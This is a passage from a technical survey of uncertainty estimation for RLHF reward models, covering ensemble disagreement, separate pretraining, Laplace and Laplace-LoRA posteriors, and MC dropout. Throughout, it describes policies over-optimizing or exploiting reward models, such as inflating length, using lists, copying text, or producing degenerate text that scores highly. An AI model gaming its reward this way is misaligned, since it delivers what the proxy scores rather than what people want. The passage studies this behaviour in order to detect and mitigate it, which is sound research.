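Gleave and Irving tested ensemble disagreement directly. They used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training, and language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the main experiment, they used an ensemble of 417-million-parameter models to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one with the highest Var[p], the variance of the predicted probabilities. Later papers sometimes call this rule BALD, but BALD uses mutual information instead.

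The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Picking the comparison with a predicted preference probability closest to 50% did not help either. Neither did Thompson sampling, which draws one ensemble member at random and picks the comparison with the highest reward according to that member.

The failure could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor way of using them, or a dataset whose comparisons are all about equally informative. To examine the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability behind each label. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated it as an oracle, and sampled new labels from its predicted probabilities, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was. They then trained ensembles on part of this data and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the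 ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

If disagreement between ensemble members reflects epistemic uncertainty, the comparisons with the most disagreement should tend to have the largest errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value in any of the tests. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated on the human labels, which shows that an ensemble can estimate total uncertainty well without estimating the epistemic part well.

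Gleave and Irving conclude that the estimates are poor and that this largely explains the failure of active learning. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not correlate perfectly with the errors. Epistemic uncertainty describes how large an error is likely to be, but the actual error may be small by luck. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, and their variance is within a factor of 2.7 of its typical value for two thirds of the comparisons. Even the exact variances would then have a rank correlation of only about 0.45 with the squared errors. If the variance differed less between comparisons, both this correlation and any benefit from choosing among the comparisons would be smaller. The oracle test therefore does not rule out that the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving themselves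 say that random choice may be a strong baseline on a task as narrow as summarization.

They also suggest that thousands of members might give adequate estimates, but this seems doubtful because the correlation was still 0.36 with 42 members, when most of the noise from having few members had already gone. For normally distributed predictions, the sampling error of a variance is about 100% of its value with 3 members and 22% with 42.

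Gleave and Irving's preferred explanation is that all the members were fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Earlier work by Christiano and colleagues had used a similar rule on simulated robots and Atari games, where it saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks, but those reward models were trained from scratch. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, which also keeps the members close to each other. Gleave and Irving suspected that useful disagreement would require several separately pretrained models.

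### Separate pretraining runs

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

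On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. They differed much more in which of many responses they scored highest. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest reward models ranked the same summary first 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not.

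Reward models that share a pretraining run hide much of the disagreement that separately pretrained models reveal. A random summary scored 0.67 on average, while the best of 64, as chosen and scored by one of the largest reward models, scored 2.88, an apparent gain of 2.21. The gain was 1.96 when measured with models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 with models from other runs. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have detected 0.25 points of overestimation, less than half of the 0.53 points detected with separately pretrained models. For the smallest reward models, it would have detected only about a quarter of the overestimation found with separately pretrained models.

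This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, and the extra diversity also improved the average reward. When the best of 64 summaries was chosen by the mean score of five of the largest reward models, it beat a summary from the original policy 90.0% of the time with separate pretraining runs and 87.3% with separate fine-tuning runs. With a single reward model, the figure was 85.3%. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have made some of the same errors. However, the separately pretrained ensemble also did better when the judge was PaLM 2, a differently trained language model.

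### Mistakes that every member shares

Separate pretraining did not stop the policy from exploiting the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against five separately pretrained reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of answers were lists, and preferred answers were lists no more often than rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries optimized for factual accuracy became short and dropped their numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Training against the individual members produced similar changes, so the members shared these faults.

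Disagreement cannot reveal such faults. Let q be the share of people who would choose the first response, and p̄ the members' average prediction. Then

average of (p_k − q)² = (p̄ − q)² + Var[p]

The left side is the members' average squared error. The members' predictions give Var[p], but not the squared error of their average, because q is unknown. If five members predict between 88% and 92% when only 30% of people would choose the response, Var[p] is 0.0002 and the squared error of the average is 0.36. Anyone who takes agreement among the members as a sign of accuracy will count this among the ensemble's most reliable predictions.

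Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, suppose people mildly prefer answers with 50 extra words, and from this one reward model learns to add 0.9 points per 50 words and another learns to add 1.1. The models then predict that people will prefer an answer with 50 extra words 71% and 75% of the time. For 500 extra words, the margins are 9 and 11, and both models predict more than 99.9%. The BALD score falls almost to zero, although no person has ever judged an answer that long. The standard deviation of the margin grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, but the average margin also grows tenfold, from 1 to 10, so the longer answer is still 9 points ahead after subtracting one standard deviation.

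Some shared errors come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports, partly from controlled training experiments, that reward models take on value biases from the pretrained models they are built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a slight but statistically significant bias towards text from a reward model's own base model or its family. An ensemble of reward models that all start from Llama would therefore share a bias towards Llama's writing, and mixing model families should help to expose it.

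Other shared errors come from the labels. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed labellers under time pressure, who had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reward models trained on such labels should all favour copying, whatever their pretraining. The error arises because the labels differ from what the developer wanted. The models would still predict the next label correctly, so this is not epistemic uncertainty in the sense used here.

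### Disagreement in large models

Larger models may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that averaging reduces variance. If 24 models' predictions have variance v and a developer averages them in groups, the variance between the averages is about v/2 for groups of two and v/12 for groups of twelve. Kirsch calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse. The mutual information for all 24 models is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them, so averaging hides the disagreement within groups but doesn't remove it. Adding members to an ordinary ensemble causes no collapse if the developer compares individual members rather than averages.

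Kirsch's more worrying hypothesis is that a wide neural network itself acts like an ensemble, because each layer sums over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. In networks trained to read handwritten digits, the mutual information did fall as the layers got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. However, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so the scores shrank without losing their order. A developer who ranks comparisons by BALD score might not notice such a collapse, but one who subtracts a fixed multiple of the disagreement from the reward would penalize too little. Kirsch notes that other explanations of the pattern are possible.

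In language models, ensemble disagreement declines slowly with size. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement about the next token (a word or word fragment). In several public model families, it fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between 0.12 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has 24% to 37% less disagreement. The error that remains after pooling the members' predictions, which includes their shared errors, fell faster, by roughly 42% to 53% for the same increase in size. By this measure, disagreement captures a growing share of the total error as models grow, though the size of the share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. Nobody has shown that the same law holds for reward models.

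The same experiments put a price on shared training. If members train together for a fraction f of the run and then continue separately, with the data in different orders, the fraction of disagreement lost is about

0.857 · f^0.445

Models that share half of their training disagree 63% less than fully independent models, and those that share 90% disagree 82% less. Among pairs that shared the first 62.5% of training, those that then trained only LoRA adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as those that continued training all their weights. By the formula, that is only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. These figures come from small models that predict text one character at a time. Fine-tuning on human comparisons changes the task more than continued pretraining does, so it may separate the members more, but the direction of the effect matches what Eisenstein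 and colleagues found with T5.

### Attempts to restore diversity

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found ordinary LoRA ensembles too uniform and added a term that rewards differences between the adapters. They stack the A matrices of all K members into one tall matrix, whose rank ranges from that of a single adapter if the members are identical to K times that if they are fully independent. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they maximize the sum of the matrix's singular values (its nuclear norm) relative to its overall size.

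With five ensemble members on Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.0%. As the policy drifted from its starting point, disagreement within an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose sharply early on, which made it hard to tell good responses from over-optimized ones. Disagreement within the diverse ensemble rose gradually.

Two features of the method make this disagreement hard to interpret. Adapters with very different weights can compute nearly the same rewards, so diversity in the A matrices does not guarantee diversity in the predictions. Zhai and colleagues also apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the members' average reward, not to each member's reward, so the loss is low whenever the average fits the labels, even if individual members' rewards do not. Members may therefore disagree on comparisons with plenty of data, where an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero.

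Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead penalized ensemble members for making similar predictions. This increased disagreement at every model size, but it also made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them. They consider the penalty pointless because most of the added disagreement reflects errors that the penalty introduced.

Kirsch looks for diversity inside an existing network. He extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide digit-recognition network by learning which rows and columns of each weight matrix to keep. The objective favoured sub-networks that were accurate and that kept different rows and columns from one another. Their mutual information was nearly as high as that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. Results with large image classifiers were mixed, and the method has not yet been shown to work on reward models.

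Independent pretraining has the best evidence behind it, and there is no way to get most of its benefit with much less compute. If five members share the first half of pretraining, they use 40% less compute (the equivalent of three full runs instead of five), but by the formula of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues they lose 63% of the disagreement between members. Sharing the first tenth saves 8% of the compute and loses 31% of the disagreement.

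## Bayesian last layers and Laplace approximations

An ensemble estimates the spread of plausible reward functions by training several of them. If the developer freezes the language model and treats only the linear reward head as uncertain, one trained model is enough, because the Laplace approximation gives a formula for the spread. This approximation replaces a posterior with a normal distribution fitted around its peak. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

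### From curvature to uncertainty

*RewardUQ* describes the standard version for reward models. The reward is θ · z, where z is the embedding and θ is the vector of the head's weights. For a comparison, let d be the embedding of the chosen response minus the embedding of the rejected one, so that the margin is θ · d. Before seeing any labels, the developer assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then

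L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θ · d) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the training comparisons. The best-fitting weights θ* minimize L, so finding them is ordinary reward-model training with a penalty on large weights. At θ* the slope of L is zero, and nearby L is close to a parabola:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The negative logarithm of a normal density is also a parabola, so the posterior is approximately normal with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Where L rises steeply, only a narrow range of weights remains plausible.

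To find H, differentiate the loss for one comparison twice. The first derivative is −(1 − p)d, where p is the predicted probability of the chosen response. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p)d, the second derivative is p(1 − p)ddᵀ. The penalty adds λ in every direction, which gives

H = Σ w · ddᵀ + λI, with w = σ′(θ* · d) = p(1 − p)

For any vector v, the standard deviation of θ · v is √(vᵀH⁻¹v). This is the uncertainty of one reward when v is a single embedding, and the uncertainty of a margin when v is the difference between two embeddings.

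Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison turns d into −d but leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so the labels affect H only through w. This weight is the fitted model's variance for a single answer to the comparison. It is 0.25 when the model predicts 50% and falls to 0.045 at a margin of 3. An answer therefore constrains the margin more when the predicted probability is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

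Training code usually averages the loss over the n comparisons, so the matching penalty is (λ/2n)‖θ‖². *RewardUQ* writes the averaged loss with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² but uses the summed loss in H. Taken literally, this means that the prior used to fit the weights has a variance n times smaller than the prior used to compute the uncertainties.

### Ninety-nine comparisons along one axis

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The developer has 99 comparisons, all with d = (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the second number never differs. Let λ = 1 and leave out w for now. H is then a diagonal matrix with entries 99 + 1 = 100 and 0 + 1 = 1. The uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

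This calculation does not use the labels. The uncertainty along the first axis would be 0.1 whether the 99 people all chose the same response or split almost evenly. Their disagreement moves the margin towards zero without widening the range around it. The method isolates epistemic uncertainty cleanly because, without w, the score depends only on how well the data cover a direction.

Restoring w brings the labels back into the calculation. The table shows the results for three cases, with BALD scores calculated from the normal distribution of the margin.

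| Labels in this direction | Fitted margin | Uncertainty without w | Uncertainty with w | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, split 50–49 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 99, unanimous | 3.35 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.006 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

In the split case w is 0.25, the entry of H is 25.75 and the uncertainty doubles to about 0.2. In the unanimous case w is only 0.033, so the margin is more uncertain than in the split case. This is correct, because 99 identical answers can barely distinguish a margin of 3 from one of 4. The predicted probability is still well constrained. One standard deviation either side of the margin covers probabilities from about 95% to 98%, compared with 45% to 55% for the split labels. The BALD score is nearly the same in both cases and about 20 times higher where nobody has given a label.

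Many developers leave w out anyway. *RewardUQ* explains that w depends on the current weights, so keeping it would require recomputing the whole sum after each round of labelling. It follows Das and colleagues, who drop w so that a new comparison only adds ddᵀ to H. Labelling a comparison then reduces the variance of its margin from s² to s²/(1 + s²). One comparison along the second axis therefore halves the variance there, which the developer can calculate before anyone labels it.

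The shortcut makes the uncertainties too small. Because w is never more than 0.25, the shortcut overstates the information in each label at least fourfold, so where data are plentiful the standard deviation is at most half what it should be. Multiplying all the uncertainties by one constant can correct for the average w but not for differences in w between directions.

The choice of λ matters most where there are no data. Raising it from 1 to 4 hardly changes the uncertainty along the first axis but halves it along the second, where the uncertainty is 1/√λ. The method can therefore rank directions by coverage quite reliably, but the size of the uncertainty on unfamiliar text is set by the assumed λ.

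### The covariance between two responses

Now compare a response with embedding (1, 1) and one with embedding (0, 1), again without w. The first reward has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 1), or about 1, and the second has a standard deviation of exactly 1. But their difference lies along the first axis, where the uncertainty is only 0.1. The unknown weight on the second axis adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels. In terms of variances,

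Var(r − r′) = Var(r) + Var(r′) − 2 Cov(r, r′) = 1.01 + 1 − 2 = 0.01

where the covariance of the two rewards is zᵀH⁻¹z′.

Suppose the fitted weights are (1, 0), so that the rewards are 1 and 0. The one-standard-deviation intervals are about 0 to 2 for the first response and −1 to 1 for the second. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if such intervals do not overlap, so this one would be unconfident. Its bounds on the preference probability, which combine opposite ends of the intervals, would be 27% and 95%. Yet the preference is settled, because the margin is 1 ± 0.1, which is ten standard deviations above zero and corresponds to a probability of 71–75%.

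The same cancellation applies to larger groups. Some reinforcement-learning methods score several responses to a prompt and train on each reward minus the group's average, a quantity called the advantage. The relevant vector is then z − z̄, where z̄ is the group's mean embedding. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this vector to calculate how far the head's weights must move before an advantage A changes sign:

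Δ = |A| / ‖z − z̄‖

Training then gives less influence to responses with a small Δ. The method needs no access to the reward model's training data, which helps when the model comes from another developer. An earlier method, AdvPO, builds a matrix from those data. But Δ treats every direction alike, as if H were a multiple of the identity matrix. In the two-axis example, deviations of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) with the same advantage have the same Δ, although their uncertainties are 0.05 and 0.5. So Δ measures how sensitive a decision is to the weights, but it is a poor measure of how well the data determine them.

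### Errors outside the head

The formula takes the embedding as given. If two Icelandic answers have the same embedding, d is zero and so is the uncertainty, as with an ensemble of heads. More generally, the uncertainty of a margin cannot exceed ‖d‖/√λ. If the language model maps unfamiliar texts to nearly the same point, the uncertainty of the margins between them will therefore be low when it should be high.

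The embedding can also misplace a text. Suppose the first axis represents formality and the language model places two Icelandic legal answers at different points along it. The 99 English labels then count as evidence about the Icelandic pair and reduce its uncertainty to 0.1, even if readers of Icelandic legal advice care about something other than formality.

A linear reward may also be the wrong form. For example, people might want jokes in party invitations and dislike them in letters of condolence, while the embedding records humour on one axis whatever the prompt. With equal numbers of both prompts, the labels along that axis split evenly. The head learns a margin near zero, and its uncertainty shrinks as labels accumulate. A better model could predict this apparent disagreement between people, so the aleatoric estimate wrongly includes the model's error.

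As the head extrapolates, the margin and its standard deviation grow in proportion, as with the ensemble that favoured ever longer answers. A penalty of one or two standard deviations therefore will not stop a policy from following a well-covered axis far beyond the data.

A better embedding reduces these errors. *RewardUQ* found that methods with frozen embeddings did much better when they started from Skywork reward models, already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, than from general-purpose Qwen 3 models. Those pairs shaped the embedding but do not appear in H. The uncertainty estimate therefore reflects how well the head's own training data determine its weights and leaves out any error from the earlier tuning.

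Zhou and Biyik (2026) say in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a method with a single-peaked normal posterior suits a single annotator, because people who differ produce a distribution with several peaks. With a linear Bradley–Terry head, however, the posterior has only one peak whoever supplies the labels. Every term of L is convex and the penalty is strictly convex, so L has exactly one minimum. If two camps of annotators disagree, the posterior peaks at a compromise and becomes narrow around it with enough labels. Several peaks are possible if the model has a separate reward for each camp, or if the network has more trainable layers, as Zhou and Biyik's do. In their test on crowd-sourced labels, none of five methods predicted people's choices well. The five included ensembles, which do not assume a normal posterior, so fitting one reward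 to everyone is a more likely cause than the shape of the posterior.

### From the head to the adapters

The posterior has to cover more of the network to account for errors in the embedding. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which extends the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters. The developer trains the adapters as usual and computes the posterior afterwards, without changing the trained weights.

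The obstacle is the size of H. Adapters of rank 8 on Llama 2 7B have about 6 million parameters, so the full matrix would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues approximate it layer by layer. For each layer they keep two smaller matrices, or factors, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and replace that layer's block of H with their Kronecker product. This ignores correlations between layers. The method treats an adapter's two thin matrices as separate layers. Each of these layers has one tiny factor and one with 4,096 rows and columns, which is as large as the weight matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid storing. They shrink the larger factor with a further low-rank approximation.

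For prediction, they treat the network as linear in its weights near θ*. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, the variance of the reward is gᵀH⁻¹g. This is the earlier formula with the gradient in place of the embedding, and the two are equal for a linear head. Two answers with the same final embedding may still have different gradients in earlier layers, in which case the variance of their margin is no longer forced to be zero. Every new response requires a backward pass through the model, which *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) names as a limitation, along with the method's memory use.

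Yang and colleagues choose λ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior, which requires no validation data. But the labels provide information about the typical size of the weights only in the directions they cover, so the method assumes that weights in other directions have a similar scale.

Laplace-LoRA made the fine-tuned model's probabilities considerably better calibrated in tests on six common-sense reasoning tasks, mostly with fewer than 10,000 training examples. Later methods train a distribution over the adapters from the start instead of fitting one afterwards. One of them, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), had the highest accuracy on five of six such tasks in its own comparison, and the lowest calibration error on two.

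These results are weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than they seem. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods under common conditions and found that temperature scaling was often competitive on the usual tests. Applied to a reward model, temperature scaling would divide every margin by the same learned constant and leave the Icelandic and photosynthesis comparisons both at 50%. A test on which it competes with a Bayesian posterior mainly measures total uncertainty. The paper also found that the methods converged to similar performance as training data increased on one task, as one would expect if they differ mainly in how they handle scarce data.

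Zhou and Biyik's approach falls between a posterior over the head and one over the whole network. They record the weights that a network passes through during initial training, extract the 200 main directions of movement, and keep a normal posterior over only those directions. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy observations, then revises the posterior after each new label without revisiting old ones. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labels each, the approach predicted held-out preferences at least as well as a Laplace approximation, dropout and five-member ensembles, and ran about five times as fast as the ensembles. The reward networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of language models.

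### A Bayesian reward model for best-of-n

The same group was the first to apply Laplace-LoRA to language reward models. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) fitted it to a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the training labels and the gold reward, so the labels did not include disagreement between people. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which allowed best-of-n selection up to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

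In their reinforcement learning example, an over-optimized policy was asked for a company that gives back to its community. It wrote that companies should "ensure quality and quality" and continued similarly for several hundred words. The small model gave the answer a reward of 7.1, and the gold reward was −0.9.

Yang and colleagues subtracted either k√Λ or kΛ from each reward, where Λ is the variance of that response's reward and k sets the strength of the penalty. In best-of-n sampling without a penalty, the gold reward started to fall once n was large. They report considerable benefits from both penalties. The penalties grew with n, which suggests that heavier selection picked more uncertain responses. The results section plots curves for several values of k and covers only best-of-n, although the conclusion mentions similar gains in reinforcement learning. Because the reward model was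 so small, the experiment is best read as an early demonstration.

The variance penalty did slightly better, especially at low KL divergence. Covariance may explain this. An uncertain component shared by all responses to a prompt shrinks the differences between their standard deviations, as the shared constants did in the earlier example. If the component is uncorrelated with the rest of the rewards, it adds the same amount to every Λ, so the differences between the variances don't change.

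An ensemble alone clearly beat the single model, and fitting Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the results further. For n members, Yang and colleagues used the variance ΣΛᵢ/n², which assumes that the members' errors are independent. This formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' fitted rewards, which people usually build an ensemble to measure. For example, five members with a variance of 1 each have a combined standard deviation of 0.45 whether their rewards are identical or ten points apart.

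### A small test in active learning

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used the last-layer version to decide which responses to compare. Their head has about 512 parameters, so H has about 260,000 entries, few enough to compute exactly. But during training they also adjusted the last two layers of the model, which have about 6 million parameters. The posterior therefore omits nearly all the parameters that the labels changed.

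For each prompt, the method draws a reward for every candidate response from the posterior and takes the candidate with the highest reward as the first response. It then chooses the second using a score that favours strong candidates and a high variance of the predicted preference probability. A parameter α sets the balance between the two, and with α = 1 the score depends only on candidate strength. PairRM, a model trained on preference data, labelled the pairs in place of a human annotator, and the baseline chose both responses at random.

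With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting (α = 0.5) reached 59.7% accuracy on new comparisons, against 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the best setting (α = 1) reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for the baseline and 58.7% for choosing the rival purely by variance. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model has enough data.

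Chance could explain much of this pattern. An accuracy near 60% on 500 test comparisons has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. In the smaller experiment, accuracy across the five settings of α ranged only from 57.7% to 59.7%, in no clear order. The baseline also did worse with more data. The experiments suggest that the selection method as a whole beats random pairs, but they offer little evidence that the variance term is responsible. However, the method uses the uncertainty even when α = 1, because it samples the first response from the posterior.

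### Confidence as an output of the network

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does not use H, and instead trains the reward model to output a confidence score along with the reward for each response. In addition to the prompt and response, the model receives N demonstrations, which are other comparisons already labelled by the standard it should apply. The outputs for two responses together define a Beta distribution over the preference probability, with mean μ and concentration τ. The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

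This format can distinguish the two predictions of 50%. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 2, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which would suit the Icelandic comparison. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 1,000, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.016, which would suit photosynthesis.

The model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, though an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. The demonstrations more clearly helped the model follow an unusual standard. When Hong and colleagues reversed the preferences in a given percentage of 64 demonstrations, the model followed the reversed preference in a similar percentage of new comparisons, within about 8 percentage points on average. If people fall into groups with different preferences, demonstrations can show the model which group it is serving, and so remove some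 of the apparent noise in pooled labels.

Whether τ measures epistemic uncertainty is another matter. The training loss for a comparison is

−E[log p] + (κ/N) · KL(Beta ‖ uniform)

where p is the probability of the chosen response and κ sets the strength of the pull towards the uniform distribution. Hong and colleagues prove that the best concentration is τ = 2 + N/κ. With κ = 0.1 and eight demonstrations, that is 82 for every comparison. The same algebra covers disputed comparisons. If a share q of people choose the first response, the best Beta distribution has parameters 1 + qN/κ and 1 + (1 − q)N/κ, which again add up to 2 + N/κ.

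So the ideal τ depends neither on whether people agree nor on how many of them have judged the comparison, whereas exact Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would give 2 + n after n labels. On unfamiliar text, the loss does not constrain τ, and the network outputs whatever its parameters happen to produce, as it does for the margin. A real network will not reach the ideal value everywhere, so τ may still vary usefully, but the paper's calibration tests check the predicted preferences, not τ.

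## Dropout as an approximate posterior

Dropout is a training technique that can produce many slightly different models from one set of weights. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's internal values (its units) to zero and divides the rest by the probability of keeping a unit (0.9 if it drops 10%), so that their average stays the same. Its original purpose was to prevent overfitting, and developers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network K times with a new random selection (a mask) each time, and treat the spread of the K outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as with an ensemble.

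Both responses in a comparison need the same dropout mask on each pass. Otherwise the margin is the difference between rewards from two different models, which adds noise unrelated to the preference.

### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the reason for treating these outputs as samples from a posterior. The exact posterior over a network's weights is intractable, so they fit a simpler distribution, Q, to it. In Q, each weight matrix is a trainable matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero, so drawing from Q is the same as applying a dropout mask. The best Q minimizes the KL divergence from Q to the posterior, which up to a constant equals

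−E_Q[log p(labels | weights)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)

Estimating the first term with one random mask per training example gives the ordinary dropout loss. With a normal prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights (weight decay). Training with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits Q, so the developer only has to sample from it.

The argument holds only if dropout is applied before every weight layer, both in training and at prediction, and the weight decay matches the prior and the number of training examples N. For classification, the weight decay is s·l²/(2N), where s is the keep probability and 1/l is the prior's standard deviation, so doubling the data halves the decay. Even when these conditions are met, training finds only the best distribution of Q's form, which may be far from the posterior.

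In Gal and Ghahramani's tests, the spread depended heavily on the type of unit in the network. They fitted networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated beyond them. With ReLU units, the usual band of two standard deviations showed the growing uncertainty, but with tanh units they drew eight standard deviations to make the band visible.

### A spread that ignores the number of labels

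Ian Osband objected in a 2016 note that dropout with a fixed rate is a poor posterior, because its spread need not shrink as data accumulate. A model with one weight is enough to see why. Let the reward margin be w·x, and let the mask z be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Each pass returns w·x·z/0.9, which has variance

w²x² · (0.9 · 0.1) / 0.9² ≈ 0.11 · w²x²

The number of labels can affect the spread only through w, which converges to a fixed value as data accumulate. The standard deviation is always a third of the margin.

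Suppose w and x are both 1 and the prior variance is 1. The Laplace approximation gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.58 after ten labels and 0.023 after ten thousand. Dropout gives 0.33 in both cases, which is too narrow for ten labels and about 15 times too wide for ten thousand. One dropout pass in ten still sets the weight to zero, a value that ten thousand labels rule out.

Osband and colleagues later proved more generally that, for any network, copying every training example a thousand times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the average loss is the same. They concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the weight decay stays fixed. But reducing the decay as N grows, as Gal and Ghahramani require, doesn't shrink the spread either, because weaker decay allows larger weights, which increase it. In a one-weight regression with unit inputs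 and unit noise, going from ten to ten thousand examples while reducing the decay this way raises the dropout variance by about 21%.

Large networks can reduce the spread by dividing the margin among many units. If 100 units each contribute a hundredth of the margin, the effects of the mask mostly average out, and the standard deviation falls from a third of the margin to a thirtieth. Training with dropout favours this arrangement because variable outputs increase the loss. However, the reduction depends on the number of units as well as on what the data support.

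For dropout applied to the input of a linear reward head, the variance of a margin is

0.11 · Σ wᵢ²dᵢ²

where d is again the difference between the two embeddings. The Laplace formula was dᵀH⁻¹d, so dropout in effect replaces H⁻¹ with a diagonal matrix whose entries depend on the size of the weights and not on how well the data cover each direction.

Dropout can assign more uncertainty to familiar comparisons than to unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example with a two-number embedding, there are 99 unanimous comparisons along the first axis and none along the second. Weight decay pulls the second weight to zero because there is no data to counteract it, and masking a zero weight has no effect. The dropout standard deviation along the second axis is therefore zero, while the Laplace standard deviation is 1. Along the first axis, a fitted margin of 3.35 gives a standard deviation of 1.1 under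 dropout and 0.49 under Laplace.

Dropout can also produce high epistemic uncertainty when people are known to be evenly split. Suppose the page-long photosynthesis answer gains 2 points for detail and loses 2 for length. The margin is zero, but its variance under dropout is 0.11 · (4 + 4), which gives a standard deviation of 0.94. Predictions within one standard deviation range from 28% to 72%, no matter how many people have already judged the pair.

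### Learning the rate from data

The usual reply is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. A developer can try several rates and keep the one that predicts held-out data best, but this takes a lot of compute for large models and must be repeated whenever the dataset grows. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) proposed learning the rate during training. They accept much of Osband's point, acknowledging that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which they describe as a degeneracy.

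For a layer with U inputs, a drop probability p and trained weights M, their method adds the following to the average loss:

(1/N) · [ l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖M‖² − U · H(p) ]

H(p) is the entropy of one unit's mask, which is highest at p = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards one half. As N grows, the term loses influence and the prediction loss dominates, which pushes the rate down because masks make predictions noisier. A 0-or-1 mask has no usable gradient with respect to p, so during training Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth random value, usually close to 0 or 1, drawn from the "concrete" distribution that gives the method its name.

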